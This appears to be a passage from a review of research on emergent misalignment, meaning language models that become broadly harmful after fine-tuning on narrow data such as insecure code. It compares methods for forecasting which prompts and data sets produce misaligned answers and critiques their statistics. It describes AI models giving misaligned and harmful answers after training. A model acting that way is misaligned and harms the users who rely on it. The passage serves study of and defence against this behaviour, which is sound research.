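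The safe early checkpoints look like a narrow solution that training finds first and then abandons, but they may instead reflect a general shift that is still too small to detect. Task scores can also level off while the training loss keeps falling, so these checkpoints need not conflict with Zhang and colleagues' result, which compares models at similar loss. Schreiber and Goldstein found the safe checkpoints by testing for misalignment and did not predict them in advance. Their finding gives developers a reason to stop training early, but developers still need the tests to know when to stop.

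### Forecasts of where misalignment will appear

Some experiments test whether a measurement taken before fine-tuning predicts the outcome. For 75 groups of unrelated prompts, Nadaf calculated how much the first training step would raise the probability of a misaligned answer relative to an aligned one. These values correlated with the actual changes over the next 375 steps, with coefficients of 0.77 to 0.80.

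Most of that success came from differences between prompts, some of which shift easily regardless of the training data. The calculation was much less useful for comparing data sets. It gave harmless chat a higher value than insecure code, and insecure code a slightly higher value than the same code presented as teaching material. In the models' written answers, however, the teaching version led to misalignment more often (4.5% to 8.0% of cases) than the insecure version (1.8% to 5.2%).

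Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used distance between activations instead. They recorded the original model's activations on the fine-tuning prompts and on 822 unrelated test prompts. The closer a test prompt's activations were to the average for the fine-tuning prompts, the more harmful the model's answer tended to be after fine-tuning. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the mean rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

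This is close to a fair forecast, but two choices make the correlation look stronger than it is. Li and colleagues reported the layer with the best correlation, which they could identify only after seeing the outcomes, although many other layers showed the same trend. They also averaged the harmfulness scores over groups of up to 20 prompts with similar distances. If, as it appears, they calculated the correlation from these averages, they removed much of the variation between prompts. For example, a correlation of −0.3 across individual prompts would become about −0.8 across averages of 20.

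For every data set except insecure code, the closest prompts were also the most open-ended, which may partly explain their harmful answers. Distance also failed to predict harmfulness when the researchers reworded prompts or added random tokens, with correlations between −0.23 and 0.07. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's own harmfulness scores did better, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.75, but researchers can fit it only after fine-tuning and testing the model. Zhang and colleagues' statistical models have the same limitation, even though they used activations from before fine-tuning to explain 20% to 50% of the variation in scores between prompts.

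These methods predict which prompts will produce the worst answers, but not whether a given data set will cause broad misalignment. Whether it does can depend on the model's earlier training. When Wen and colleagues fine-tuned different OLMo3 checkpoints on the same insecure code, some became more misaligned and others became slightly less so.

The generalization a network adopts can also depend on the form of the data. Li and colleagues rewrote training examples without changing their content, for instance by turning bad medical advice into computer code, and the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average. The greater distance between the code versions and the test questions can explain this drop. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that when a few good examples seemed to reverse misalignment almost at once, the length of the responses explained most of the effect. When the researchers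 evened out the lengths, further training could make the models misaligned again. A forecast based only on what the examples mean would have missed the effect of length.
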